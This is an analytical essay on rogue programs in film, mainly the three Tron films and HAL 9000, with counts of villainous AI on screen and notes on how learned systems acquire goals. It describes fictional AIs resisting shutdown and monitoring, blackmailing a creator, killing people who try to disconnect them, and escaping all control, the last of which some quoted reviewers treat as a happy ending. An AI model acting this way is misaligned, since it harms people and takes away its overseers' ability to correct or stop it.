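# Tron and Hollywood's rogue programs, and how they shape expectations of AI autonomy

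## Rogue programs on film and the terms needed to discuss them

In Disney's *Tron* (1982), an executive named Ed Dillinger learns that the Master Control Program, the software that runs his company's computers, plans to break into the Pentagon's systems. Dillinger, who wrote the program, objects. It replies that it has become more than two thousand times smarter since he wrote it. He backs down when it threatens to give the press proof that he stole the video games that made his career.

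A rogue program here means fictional software that stops serving its makers and pursues its own aim. Film-makers have used such programs steadily since the 1960s, and *Tron* itself had sequels in 2010 and 2025. For most of that time, audiences had no real machine to compare them with. Oliveira and Yadollahi (2023), who analyzed films about sociable robots, remark that many people first encounter such robots in films and news reports. This raises two questions. The first is how programs in these stories come to refuse their makers, and whether real software could do so in the same way. The second is what the stories lead people to expect, including cinema-goers, officials and campaigners. A newer worry, related to the second question, is that AI models now learn from text that includes these stories.

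### An older plot than the computer

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) traces stories of rogue creations back to the golem of Jewish folklore, an artificial figure that obeys a human master but escapes his control in many of the tales. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the master is a scientist who stitches a creature together from dead bodies. It escapes and kills his family and friends in revenge for having been made. A century later, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and showed a whole workforce in revolt. Its robots are biological rather than mechanical, and they rise against the people who manufactured them to do labor. Osawa and colleagues note that in stories of this kind, usually nobody can foresee the revolt.

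So the rebellion plot was complete before anyone had built an electronic computer, and it was not based on how software works. When a film about a rogue program resembles a real system, the resemblance needs an explanation other than foresight.

By the 1930s Isaac Asimov was already tired of stories about robots that destroyed their creators, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *I, Robot*, and at nineteen he wrote a different kind of story, "Robbie" (1940). He later named the fear behind the old plot the "Frankenstein complex" and gave his own robots three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. People have since taken the laws more seriously than the stories warrant. Chiba University in Japan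 drew on them for a robot charter, as did the drafters of a robot ethics charter in South Korea. Yet Osawa and colleagues call the laws merely a narrative device, and point out that most of the stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) depend on behavior that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. Film took over both the robot that rebels and the robot that gets into trouble by following its rules.

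Paula Murphy, who studied more than 50 films for a book, begins her account in The Conversation (2024) in 1956, the year a summer workshop at Dartmouth College made artificial intelligence a named research field. That same year, the obliging Robby the Robot appeared in *Forbidden Planet*, and a year later he returned in *The Invisible Boy* to defeat an evil supercomputer. Films have thus shown both friendly and hostile machines almost from the start. Murphy finds that the fear of machines stays much the same while its setting changes with the times, from the Cold War to the space race, then to video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. She also sees more sympathetic machines in recent decades.

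### Written programs and learned systems

The Master Control Program is a program in the ordinary sense of 1982, meaning that a person wrote its code. A programmer who writes a spam filter this way lists conditions, such as a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if it mentions a lottery and comes from an unknown address. The filter may contain mistakes, but anyone who can read the code can find the line behind each decision. According to *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025), early AI researchers likewise believed that they could define a model of intelligence explicitly, store its knowledge as symbols and rules, and describe thinking as formal operations on those symbols. In the 1980s, researchers developed a rival approach, connectionism, in which knowledge is stored as numbers and mostly isn't written out in a form people can read.

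The AI systems in the news today descend from connectionism. They are learned systems, meaning software whose behavior comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. To make a learned spam filter, developers collect many thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. They start with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula whose adjustable numbers are set at random. A training procedure feeds in a message, compares the network's output with the correct label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the filter works, often better than one written by hand. The developers chose the data and wrote the training procedure, but the training produced the filter's rule. They cannot simply look that rule up, though they can test how the filter behaves.

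Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through this in stages. The first is **pretraining**, in which the network receives very large amounts of text and learns to predict which fragment of a word comes next. Nobody teaches it grammar, history or how stories usually go, but knowing them helps it predict. The result is a system that continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because that is what follows on many web pages.

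**Post-training** turns this into an assistant with a particular character. Developers train the model further on example conversations and on judgments of which of two answers is better, until it reliably answers questions, keeps a certain tone and declines certain requests.

Much of post-training uses **reinforcement learning**, or training by reward. The system tries something, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A model learning to write computer code might score a point whenever its code passes a set of tests. The developers decide what earns the point, and the model learns how to earn it by trial and error.

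Finally, an **agent** is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, whereas a chatbot replies and stops. To build an agent, developers connect the same sort of model to a web browser, a file system or a command line and run it in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The loop can run for a long time without anyone checking on it.

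In this report, an independent goal is an aim that a program pursues although its designers did not intend it. If someone wrote the program line by line, a story seems to need an event to explain such a goal, and films supply one, such as a lightning strike, an awakening or an order that contradicts another order. The designers of a learned system, however, never wrote its goal into the program. They wrote down something they could score and hoped that training on it would produce the goal they intended.

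### What "autonomy" means

People who call an AI system autonomous may mean that it acts without supervision, that it has goals nobody gave it, or that it is conscious. These are separate properties. A robot vacuum cleaner works unsupervised, but its manufacturer set its task and few people think it feels anything. A learned system might acquire a goal nobody gave it during training, while a human still approves every step it takes. A newborn baby is conscious but can do very little independently.

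Films usually combine autonomy with self-awareness and a desire to survive. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* describes a survey of AI characters in films, animation, literature and games, which range from simple tools through helpers and partners to autonomous agents with goals of their own. On that scale, more autonomy means more than working unattended. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) sorts fictional robots into four levels of intelligence. At the lowest level, a person operates the machine by hand. Robots at the second level can carry out a mission under uncertainty, and those at the third make decisions according to circumstances. The top level is self-awareness, defined as "self-awareness and self-rule", so one label covers both. The paper reports that film-makers show little interest in the lower levels,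 and that robots near the top come to regard themselves as living beings and develop a desire to survive.

This seems right as an account of how films work. Peiro and colleagues read *Blade Runner* (1982) similarly. In their reading, its artificial workers acquire emotions, which make them independent and so able to break out of their programming. As an account of machines, though, it treats separate claims as one. Becoming conscious would not by itself give a program any particular goal, and a program that isn't conscious can still pursue something its designers never intended if they chose the wrong score for it to maximize.

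Films have practical reasons for the merger, since an audience can see a face but not a goal. Of the 108 robots that Saffari and colleagues counted, 74 are humanoid, and 68 of those interact with people at something close to a human level. They predict that viewers have come to expect the same of real robots, but concede that it would take questionnaires to find out. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about researchers and the public. It argues that people readily attribute human qualities to things that are not human and that media images of AI lean toward robots that threaten mankind, which together make inflated claims about AI easy to believe. The paper supports the first claim with a review of social science. The claim about media is an assertion about what appears on screen, which other people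 have tried to count.

### How often films show AI, and how often as the villain

Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, the largest count available, found that AI is villainous in about half of its film appearances, a proportion that has held steady for seventy years. This does not support the common view that AI is "almost always the bad guy", which the German broadcaster DW repeated in the title of its video *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). The count used a model trained to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries, identify films with an AI character, and classify that character as a friend or foe of humanity. AI became more common on screen in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and it features in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade.

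Together, the two figures suggest that roughly one mainstream film in fourteen now has a villainous AI. That is a lot of films, but the AI is villainous in half of the films that feature one, which is far from "almost always".

The count is uncertain because the post gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, so it is unclear how many friendly robots were labeled hostile, or the reverse. A plot summary also gives limited evidence about a character, and some films don't fit either label, such as *Terminator 2* (1991), which has one heroic machine and one murderous one. The category "AI character" is broad, covering both C-3PO and HAL 9000, the shipboard computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and a count of only disembodied programs might give a different ratio. Still, for "almost always" to be right, the classifier would have to be wrong about a large share of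 all the films it marked as friendly, and its errors would have to run in one direction.

Smaller studies in which people sorted the films have produced similar figures. Nadine Hammele's 2024 book on AI in film covers Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s and uses a narrow definition that excludes cyborgs and alien robots. Kurpicz-Briki summarizes its results in *Threat, liberation and relationship*. In 29 films the AI is a threat, to a whole society in 15 and to individuals in 14. In 21 films the AI is in danger, and the story follows its liberation from humans who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. Another 20 are about love, parenthood or friendship between a human and an AI, and most of those relationships go badly. If each film belongs to only one group, the AI is a threat in about two films in five. Hammele also found that dangerous machines were strong or hard to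 destroy in films from the 1970s to the 1990s, but tended to be cunning, manipulative or well connected in the 2010s.

Oliveira and Yadollahi looked at 34 films and franchises with sociable robots and found that they portray the robots as either extremely good company or violent and destructive, with good company slightly more common. Films about sociable robots may inevitably include more friendly machines than films about military computers.

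Saffari and colleagues found that of 59 robots in the role of servant or assistant, 49 show considerable loyalty to their owners and ten betray them. This is the most favorable figure in any of the counts, but it should be read with some caution. Saffari and colleagues describe their 134 titles as among the best in science fiction, but a title needed only a score above 5 out of 10 on the film database IMDb, and the list includes television series. About a third of the titles date from the five years before the study and fewer than 6% from before 1980, so the list includes little from HAL's era. Nearly all are in English, most of them from the United States and Western Europe, and the researchers call the lack of Japanese animation a huge drawback. Restricting the question to servants also leaves out most of the soldiers, the category that includes the Terminators.

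The study by Peiro and colleagues is the easiest to misquote. They searched IMDb for films about robots and AI, found 113, and ran 565 pages of synopses through a program called Alceste, which groups passages by the words they share. It produced six groups. They named the largest "antagonist", with 27% of the classified text, and the next "support", with 22%; the other four concern relationships between humans and AI, missions to save humanity, rule by systems, and government institutions. These percentages are shares of text, not of films, so a franchise with long synopses counts for more than a single film with a short one. The program could place only 73% of the text in any group. The vocabulary is another reason for care, because the software to a fair extent separated gunfights on the ground from gunfights in space. The typical words of the "antagonist" group include *grab*, *door*,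 *shoot*, *gun* and *truck*, and its passages come mainly from the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* (1987) and the animated film *9* (2009). Those of the "support" group include *ship*, *rebel*, *battle* and *planet*, and its passages come largely from *Star Wars*. Kurpicz-Briki reports that an IMDb search for "artificial intelligence" returned 735 hits as early as 2020, so the 113 films are not all the films that deal with AI, although Peiro and colleagues suggest they are.

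None of these counts weights a film by the size of its audience, which may be why the common view persists despite them. A forgotten film with a helpful robot offsets *The Terminator* in a tally of titles, but not in people's memories. When Stat Significant considers which characters left a lasting impression, rather than frequency, it names HAL 9000, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* (1999) and the machines of the *Terminator* films, all of which try to kill somebody.

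## Three kinds of independent program in the Tron films

Disney's three *Tron* films all feature dangerous programs, but the danger has a different cause in each. In *Tron* (1982), the Master Control Program, or MCP, grows until it no longer needs the man who wrote it. In *Tron: Legacy* (2010), the villain Clu follows his maker's instructions, which leads to a massacre. *Tron: Ares* (2025) follows two programs from the same company. Ares stops obeying because he has come to care about someone, while Athena keeps following orders and kills to carry them out.

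Only the MCP and Ares rebel, and Ares is the hero. The third film uses "directive" for the order a maker gives a program. The word suits all three films, since their programs differ mainly in what they do with their directives.

### Users and programs

The first film depicts the inside of a computer as a country where programs are people. Each program looks like the human who wrote it, whom the programs call its User, so most of the cast play two parts. Bruce Boxleitner plays both Alan Bradley, a programmer at the company ENCOM, and Tron, the security program Bradley wrote. David Warner plays the executive Ed Dillinger and Sark, second-in-command to the Master Control Program (MCP), which he also voices.

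Programs regard Users much as people regard gods. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, cites the scene in which a bright light shines down on Tron and his face fills with joy as he contacts Alan. The MCP wants to end this faith, so it forces programs to renounce their Users and sends those who resist to fight in deadly video games. Few of the prisoners are warriors. A program named Crom protests, in dialogue quoted on Movie Mistakes' *Tron (1982)* page, that he only calculates compound interest at a savings and loan.

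Walter Gibbs, the elderly scientist who co-founded ENCOM, holds a milder version of the programs' belief. He tells Dillinger that programmers' spirit remains in every program they design, and TV Tropes treats this as the closest the series comes to explaining why its programs are so human. The idea may also explain why some programs are bad, since Dillinger is a thief and both programs that Warner plays take what belongs to others.

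This country has a dictator because of how companies used computers at the time. A large firm typically owned a mainframe, a single expensive machine that employees shared through terminals on their desks. Whoever ran the machine decided which files each person could open and which programs could run, and an employee who lost access couldn't do the work on another computer. Early in the film, in an exchange that IMDb quotes, Alan complains that he had Tron almost ready when Dillinger cut off everyone with his level of access. Gibbs answers that computers are just machines and can't think. When Alan says that some programs will be thinking soon, Gibbs predicts that people will then stop thinking.

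### The Master Control Program outgrows its maker

The MCP began as a chess program. Dumont, an old program who guards the link between programs and their Users, reveals this to Sark under torture, saying that the MCP "started small and he'll end small". Accounts differ on who wrote it. Fandom, the fan encyclopedia, calls it Dillinger's chess program, which fits Dillinger's claim that he wrote the MCP. Others say that Gibbs wrote the chess program and Dillinger took it over. Dillinger put it in charge of ENCOM's mainframe and used it to steal video games from a young programmer named Kevin Flynn.

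The MCP turns against people as it grows, without a single moment of awakening like that of Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films. It breaks into the computers of other companies and government departments, captures the programs it finds useful, and absorbs their functions. In the 1982 press account *TRON*, Christie credits it with "a knack for patching into others' computers", including the Pentagon's. Crom is presumably in the games because of one of these raids.

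When Dillinger asks what it wants with the Pentagon, the MCP replies that it wants the same thing from the Kremlin. It is bored with corporations and claims that, with the information it can reach, it could run things 900 to 1,200 times better than any human. The film offers little more motive than this. The goal is clearly independent, since nobody at ENCOM intended a chess program to govern the world, but the film never explains how skill at chess or at managing a mainframe turned into a wish to rule. The closest it comes is the idea that a program with enough power will want more, as a tyrant would. TCM, the classic-film channel, compares *Tron* to *Metropolis* (1927) as a story of tyranny and describes the MCP as running amok without fear even of its maker.

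Dillinger is the person best placed to stop the Master Control Program, but he gives in when it threatens to expose his theft. An executive with nothing to hide could have had the machine switched off. Already in the 1982 film, then, a person shares the blame with the program, which is easy to overlook because the program has the more memorable voice.

Alan is the other person who might have stopped the MCP. When he goes to Dillinger about his lost access, Dillinger asks whether Tron is part of the MCP. Alan says no, it will "run independently" and can also watch the MCP. After Alan leaves, the MCP tells Dillinger that it can't risk having an independent program monitor it.

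"Independent" has two meanings here. Tron runs separately from the MCP but serves Alan, whereas the MCP serves nobody. In a magazine's note on a cover picture from the film, reproduced on the website DIX Project, the writer reserves the word for the second meaning, stating that among the inhabitants of the computer world, only the MCP "has true independence". On this view, Tron is one more program with a User behind him. The film uses a program still under human control to oppose one that has escaped it.

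Flynn, Alan and their colleague Lora Baines break into ENCOM to unlock Tron. The MCP uses an experimental laser to convert Flynn into data and puts him into the games. He escapes with Tron, who reaches a communications tower and gets the information he needs from Alan to destroy the MCP. In the last battle, Flynn jumps into the MCP's beam to distract it, which opens a gap in its shield that Tron attacks through. Destroying the MCP lifts every restriction on access, and the captured programs can communicate with their Users again. When Dillinger arrives at work the next morning, he finds that the MCP has been deactivated and his theft has been made public.

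In *Tron: Legacy*, somebody corrupts Tron, the watchdog program, and he spends most of the sequel fighting for the wrong side. This possibility doesn't come up in the original film.

### How the story took shape

Steven Lisberger, who directed *Tron*, had the idea in 1976, when he saw a reel of computer animation and paid close attention to the early video game *Pong*. He was frustrated that computers and video games seemed to belong to a clique, and he wanted to make a film that would open their world to everyone. The plot follows fairly directly from that complaint, since it ends with everyone regaining access. According to the American Society of Cinematographers, Lisberger and his producer, Donald Kushner, already had a treatment when they moved to the West Coast in 1977 to set up an animation studio, so the story predates Disney's involvement.

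Bonnie MacBird wrote the first drafts of the screenplay with a good deal of input from Lisberger. Alan Kay, a computer scientist known for his early designs for personal computers, read a brief mention of the project in *Variety* and got in touch. He became the film's adviser and persuaded Lisberger to use real computer-generated images instead of imitating them by hand. Kay, who wanted people to have computers of their own, was MacBird's model for Alan Bradley, the programmer who writes a program to keep the central machine in check. MacBird and Kay later married.

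MacBird's version was lighter than the finished film. She imagined Flynn as a comic part and suggested Robin Williams for it. After Disney took on the project in 1980, rewrites made the story more serious, reduced its science and added quasi-religious themes. None of her dialogue survived, and she later recalled a bitter dispute over the writing credits. The fourth draft, *TRON* (Haas, 1981), from April 1981, reflects these changes. A narrator introduces programs as electronic assistants that people created to calculate, heal and think, and then asks whether they are only electrical impulses "or are they a new form of life?" The question is as much religious as technical, and the ISOs in *Legacy* and Ares are later attempts to answer it.

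*Tron* cost $17 million to make and earned about $50 million, a moderate success. Critics admired the images but found the story incoherent, though the film later gained a cult following. In SlashFilm's *Tron's Creator Thinks The Original Disney Movie Got One Thing Very Wrong*, Lisberger says he is tired of apocalyptic predictions about technology and finds AI's mistakes charming. He would be more scared if somebody claimed that AI never makes mistakes. He argues that artists should kick the technology around before it kicks them around.

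### Clu does what Flynn told him to do

By the time of *Tron: Legacy*, Flynn has taken over ENCOM and secretly built a new computer world, the Grid. He can't be there all the time, so he makes a program in his own image to run it and names it Clu, after a hacking program that the MCP had destroyed. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, Flynn tells the newly created Clu, "You will create the perfect system," and Clu repeats the sentence in the first person. That sentence is the whole directive, with no definition of perfection, no explanation of how Clu would recognize a finished system, and no limit on how far the system extends.

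Clu's instructions stay the same from then on, but Flynn changes. Programs that nobody wrote appear in the Grid. Flynn names them isomorphic algorithms, or ISOs, and believes that what he learns from them will transform medicine, science and philosophy. He decides that the control, order and perfection he had hoped to find in the system never meant anything, but the film doesn't show him telling Clu this.

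One night, as Flynn is leaving for the portal home, Clu stops him and asks, "Am I still to create the perfect system?" Flynn says yes. Clu tells Flynn that he has been corrupted and attacks him. Tron holds Clu off while Flynn runs, and Flynn never sees Tron in his old form again. Clu goes on to destroy the ISOs, whom he regards as an imperfection, which Flynn calls genocide.

Clu's question makes it hard to see him as a simple traitor. He asks whether his order still stands, and when Flynn, the only person entitled to change it, confirms it, Clu acts at once. He reasons that if the system must be perfect, programs that appear without a plan are flaws in it, and a man who protects them has become a flaw too. In Clu's view, Flynn has abandoned the project. But Flynn never intended anyone to kill the ISOs, so Clu's campaign against them is an independent goal, which he derives from an order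 he never gives up.

Clu next wants to leave the Grid. The portal opens only from the outside and closes after about eight hours, and a program can pass through it only with the identity disc that Flynn carries. Clu sends a message to Alan's old pager, hoping to lure somebody in. Flynn's son Sam comes, which opens the portal, and Flynn leaves his hiding place to rescue him. Clu has also been preparing an army. He can't write new programs, only destroy or repurpose existing ones, so he converts the Grid's inhabitants into soldiers. He promises them that they will rid the new system of its imperfection, by which he now means the human world. Flynn had predicted this when he asked Sam what could be more imperfect than the human world.

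Flynn had one easy chance to stop Clu, when Clu asked his question. Afterwards, he can stop Clu only through reintegration, which would merge Clu back into him and kill them both. Fighting has only made Clu stronger, so Flynn stays in hiding and hopes that other programs will overthrow Clu. Sam realizes that somebody on the outside could delete Clu with a single keystroke. But Flynn vanished twenty years earlier without telling anyone where the Grid was, so no one outside knows that Clu exists.

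Clu reprogrammed Tron, the watchdog from the first film, rather than killing him, and Tron now hunts Users as a masked enforcer called Rinzler. During the final chase, Rinzler recognizes Flynn, remembers that he fights for the Users, and crashes into Clu's aircraft. Clu survives and reaches the portal first.

There Clu pleads that he did everything Flynn ever asked. "I know you did," Flynn replies. Clu insists that he executed the plan. "As you saw it," Flynn answers. Clu then accuses him of breaking a promise that they would change the world together, and Flynn admits it and apologizes. He says that perfection is unknowable, and that Clu couldn't have known this because Flynn didn't know it when he made Clu. Flynn then reintegrates with Clu, and both die. Sam escapes with Quorra, the last of the ISOs, then backs up the Grid and shuts it down.

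The directive, not a grudge against Flynn, explains why Clu wiped out the ISOs, who had done nothing to him. He also makes his strongest claim to have followed it at the end, to Flynn's face, when he has no crowd to impress. Clu can still be read as an ordinary tyrant who uses the directive as an excuse, because he tells his troops that Flynn is a false god who tried to enslave them, demands loyalty to himself and plainly enjoys the arena.

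The Bulwark's *Tron's Evolving Vision of the Technological Present* points out that *Legacy* has no wicked executive urging Clu on, and concludes that the film presents the Grid as hostile even without human interference, an outside force that was always going to intrude. It is right about the executive, but its conclusion overlooks the scene of Clu's creation and Flynn's own verdict. When Sam remarks that the Grid must have been something before Clu screwed it up, his father corrects him: "He's me. I screwed it up." *Legacy* took about $410 million against a budget of $170 million, and it reached a far larger audience than the original with the idea that a well-meaning man could cause a catastrophe by giving an order he later outgrew.

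### Ares disobeys and Athena obeys

In *Tron: Ares*, programs enter the human world instead of people entering the digital one. They come through a laser that works like a 3D printer for digital designs, but everything it makes crumbles after 29 minutes. Two companies are racing to find Flynn's "permanence code", which removes the limit. Eve Kim, who now runs ENCOM, wants to use it to feed people and cure diseases, while her rival Julian Dillinger, Ed's grandson, wants to sell soldiers.

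Ares, the hero of the third film, is Julian's prototype. Julian built him as a security program and calls him Master Control, the villain's title in the first film. In Scraps from the Loft's *Tron: Ares* transcript, when Ares first wakes up and asks who he is, Julian corrects "who" to "what". At a sales demonstration, he calls Ares the ultimate soldier and "100% expendable", since Julian can always print another. When a general asks why Julian thinks he can contain something so sophisticated, Julian assures him that the most advanced failsafes are in place and that Ares is predictable and controllable.

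Ares begins to change before anyone is kind to him. On an early visit to the human world, he notices the rain and lets an insect settle in his hand. He tells Athena, his second-in-command, that he met a mother and a son and that it was raining. Athena can define rain, but she doesn't understand what he means by feeling it. During a raid on ENCOM's computers, he goes against his programming and tries to save an injured program named Caius, until Julian pulls Ares out. When Ares asks why Caius wasn't restored, Julian calls Caius dysfunctional and says he deletes any program that operates outside its directive. While trying to find Eve, Ares also reads every private message she has written and learns how much she misses her dead sister.

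Julian captures Eve, who still has the code in her memory. Ares tells him that extracting it would kill her, and Julian orders him to go ahead. Instead, Ares tells Athena that Julian is unavailable and that she must wait. He then offers to get Eve out if she finds him the permanence code. At this point his disobedience is partly selfish, because he wants to live and says he wants the code for himself.

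After Ares and Eve escape, her colleagues send him into a preserved copy of Flynn's original computer system, where he meets a version of Flynn. Flynn asks why a malfunctioning program wants to live. Ares says it is no longer about him, because a friend is in danger. He also admits that he prefers Depeche Mode to a great classical composer, tries to explain why, and finally calls it a feeling. Flynn is delighted and gives him the code. By then, Ares has gone from curiosity to sympathy, and from wanting to survive to risking his life for someone else.

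Athena starts from much the same position. When she reports that Ares is malfunctioning, Julian tells her to eliminate any threat to the directive. After Ares flees, Julian makes her the new Master Control and orders her to bring back Eve and the code "by any means necessary".

Soon afterwards Julian's mother, Elisabeth, takes over again as the company's chief executive and tries to turn off the lasers. Athena stabs her to death and announces, "Impediment eliminated." When Julian asks in horror what she has done, Athena repeats his own words to him and begins scanning for further impediments. She has killed the person with the best claim to give her orders, but this doesn't trouble her, because her directive came from Julian and Elisabeth was in its way.

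Athena then flies one of the Grid's warships into the city and seizes Eve. Ares fights her but can't beat her for good, because the company's computers can print her again whenever her time runs out. Eve's colleagues get into Dillinger Systems' network and shut it down, so nothing it has made can return. As Athena crumbles in Ares's arms, she asks whether he ever considered what his wish for a life meant for their creator, and tells him she followed her directive. He says, "I know," which is nearly what Flynn told Clu.

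The ending leaves Ares free. Nobody can recall or delete him, and the 29-minute limit no longer applies. He travels the world and sends Eve a postcard saying that the world isn't ready to meet him yet. The first two films end once the dangerous program is dead, but this one presents it as good news that a program with superhuman strength has no master.

The film barely explains why Ares and Athena turn out so differently. Both come from the same company and serve the same man. Athena has a moment of awareness when a sprinkler system soaks her just before she crumbles, but it doesn't change what she does next. Magdalene, an Indonesian magazine, attributes the change in Ares to Eve, saying that he takes on human emotions after she spares him. Matt Zoller Seitz (2025), in *TRON: Ares*, a four-star review for RogerEbert.com, finds gentle instincts in him from his first steps outside, and the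 scenes with the rain and with Caius support this. Ares is already capable of sympathy, and Eve gives him someone to feel it for. Julian mentions that Ares has billions of lines of code unique to him, which might explain the difference, but nobody in the film follows this up.

The film focuses more on what sort of being Ares becomes. Its director, Joachim Rønning, told The Walt Disney Company that the heart of the film is Ares discovering what it takes to be human. Seitz places it in an old line of stories, noting that Ares finds a sentence from *Frankenstein* while researching Eve: "I am fearless, and therefore powerful." Julian compares Ares to Pinocchio.

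### The argument over *Tron: Ares*

Reviewers disagreed about what this implies about AI. *Tron: Ares Reminds Us That Artificial Intelligence Is Not the Enemy*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, offers the simplest interpretation. It takes the film to mean that people should worry about the humans who develop and use AI for malicious ends, and that a hyperadvanced AI is nothing compared with military contractors.

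Julian's behavior supports this reading. He tells Ares a story in which Ares obeys every command and Julian makes a trillion dollars and writes his name "on the face of time in blood". The Bulwark calls him everything people fear from a Peter Thiel or an Elon Musk, and regards the film as a return to the tech-obsessed executive of 1982. Seitz singles out the sales pitch in which Julian compares military AI to a car that somebody is already building, so that the only question is who will hold the keys. Seitz recognizes this as a self-justifying argument that people hear every day. At the end, Julian escapes the police by sending himself into his company's damaged computer world, where a disc that belonged to Sark transforms him, so any fourth film may well have a human villain.

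Reason's lesson fits Ares well but doesn't explain Athena as easily. Julian is ruthless and knowingly orders Eve's death, but he doesn't want anyone to kill his mother. She dies because he gave an open-ended order to a program that applied it without exceptions. A kinder man could make the same mistake, as Flynn does in *Legacy*. *Tron: Ares* therefore contains two dangers, a malicious user and a program that takes orders literally, and changing the owner removes only the first.

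Other critics objected to the comfort the film offers. The title of one essay, *Tron: Ares Wants to Gaslight You About the Future of AI*, is a much harsher charge than anything in Reason's review. The blog 100catholicmovies criticizes the film's solution for depending more on AI redeeming itself than on people making the right decisions, so that the robots have to humanize the humans.

The blog has a point. Julian's failsafes fail, and the general's doubts about them were justified. Eve survives because of a program's sympathy, which nobody designed, tested or even wanted. In a television interview, she suggests that an AI's "major malfunction" might turn out to be "just benevolence". The plot proves her right but gives no reason to expect the same from the next program, Athena. The blog does understate what the human characters do, though. Eve destroys her only copy of the code to keep it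 from Julian, Elisabeth dies trying to shut the lasers down, and Eve's colleagues finally stop Athena.

Several reviewers thought the film barely made an argument. Washington Square News (2025), New York University's student newspaper, notes that Julian promotes his technology's military uses to shareholders, but says the film instead tells a simpler story about a program that wants to live. The Colgate Maroon-News, another student paper, dismisses it as part of a run of Disney "reboot slop". The critics' consensus on Rotten Tomatoes praises the neon and the soundtrack but calls the story too programmatic to feel human.

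## Films in which the program's orders cause the disaster

At the end of their films, Clu and Athena both insist that they did what their makers told them to. Programs like them have appeared on screen since 1968. The harm they cause follows from orders that people gave and does not depend on the program becoming self-aware or resenting anyone.

### HAL 9000 and the secret mission

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL reports that a part in the antenna, the ship's link to Earth, is about to fail. Bowman brings the part inside and finds nothing wrong with it. He and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole outside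 the ship, turns off the hibernating astronauts' life support, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's higher functions one module at a time.

The best-known explanation comes from Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick. HAL's basic task was to report information accurately, but officials on Earth also ordered it to hide from Bowman and Poole that the real purpose of the voyage was to follow up the discovery of an alien object. Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) sets this out at length, but the idea already appears in his novel *2001*, published within months of the film's premiere. Dennett and Stork (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, quote a passage in which HAL is aware only of "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" and has begun to make mistakes. The sequel adds that HAL concluded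 it could keep the secret without lying to anyone if the crew were dead.

In the 1984 film sequel, HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, blames the White House. He says that "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie" and became paranoid because it didn't know how. *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, a page in an online study of computers on screen, suggests that audiences who had lived through the 1970s would have found this explanation plausible.

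The original film supports only part of Clarke's account. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its series has ever distorted information, but this is a claim about its record, not an order. Later it tells Bowman that it can't shake off a suspicion that something about the mission is odd, and seconds afterwards it reports the faulty part. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded briefing reveals that only HAL knew the purpose of the voyage during the flight. The timing of the fault report hints that the secret troubled HAL, but nobody on screen mentions a conflict between orders or suggests that HAL killed to resolve one. HAL's stated reason is that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardize.

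Kubrick considered explaining HAL's behavior in the film. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces part of a draft script in which a second HAL, meant to explain what the first is doing, assures Bowman that he is right to disconnect it. The finished film leaves out the second HAL. Kubrick's explanation also differed from Clarke's. In a 1969 interview quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, he attributed the breakdown to an "acute emotional crisis" because HAL couldn't face the evidence that it had made a mistake. This fits a 1966 note of Kubrick's, quoted by the film scholar Abrams, which describes HAL as a conscious being capable of pain and pleasure. The film is consistent with either man's explanation.

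### HAL's orders as a puzzle

Clarke's explanation is precise enough to work through. Suppose that HAL has three orders:

1. Tell every living crew member the truth, in full, about the ship and its mission.
2. Let no living crew member learn the mission's purpose before the ship arrives.
3. Make sure the mission succeeds.

HAL can complete the mission alone, and in the novel it has orders to do so in an extreme emergency. While Bowman and Poole are alive and awake, it can't obey both of the first two orders. Its options look like this:

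| What HAL could do | 1. Tell the truth | 2. Keep the secret | 3. Complete the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the crew the purpose | Obeyed | Broken | Obeyed |
| Lie about the purpose | Broken | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Refuse to discuss it | Broken, since HAL must report in full | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Let the crew disconnect it | Obeyed | Obeyed | Broken, in HAL's view |
| Kill the crew | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |

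Only the last option, killing the crew, breaks none of the orders. The first two orders apply only to living crew members, so HAL can't break them once the crew is dead. Nothing in the three orders weighs against causing five deaths, so a program that checks only these orders will choose to kill the crew. A person in HAL's position would probably ask Earth to lift the secrecy, but HAL would still be concealing the mission's purpose while it waited for an answer, and Earth might refuse.

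The obvious fix is to add a fourth order to keep the crew alive. Killing the crew would then no longer satisfy every order, but the program might still do it. Every option in the table would break exactly one order, so a program that only counts broken orders would rank lying and killing equally. The program also needs a ranking of the orders by importance.

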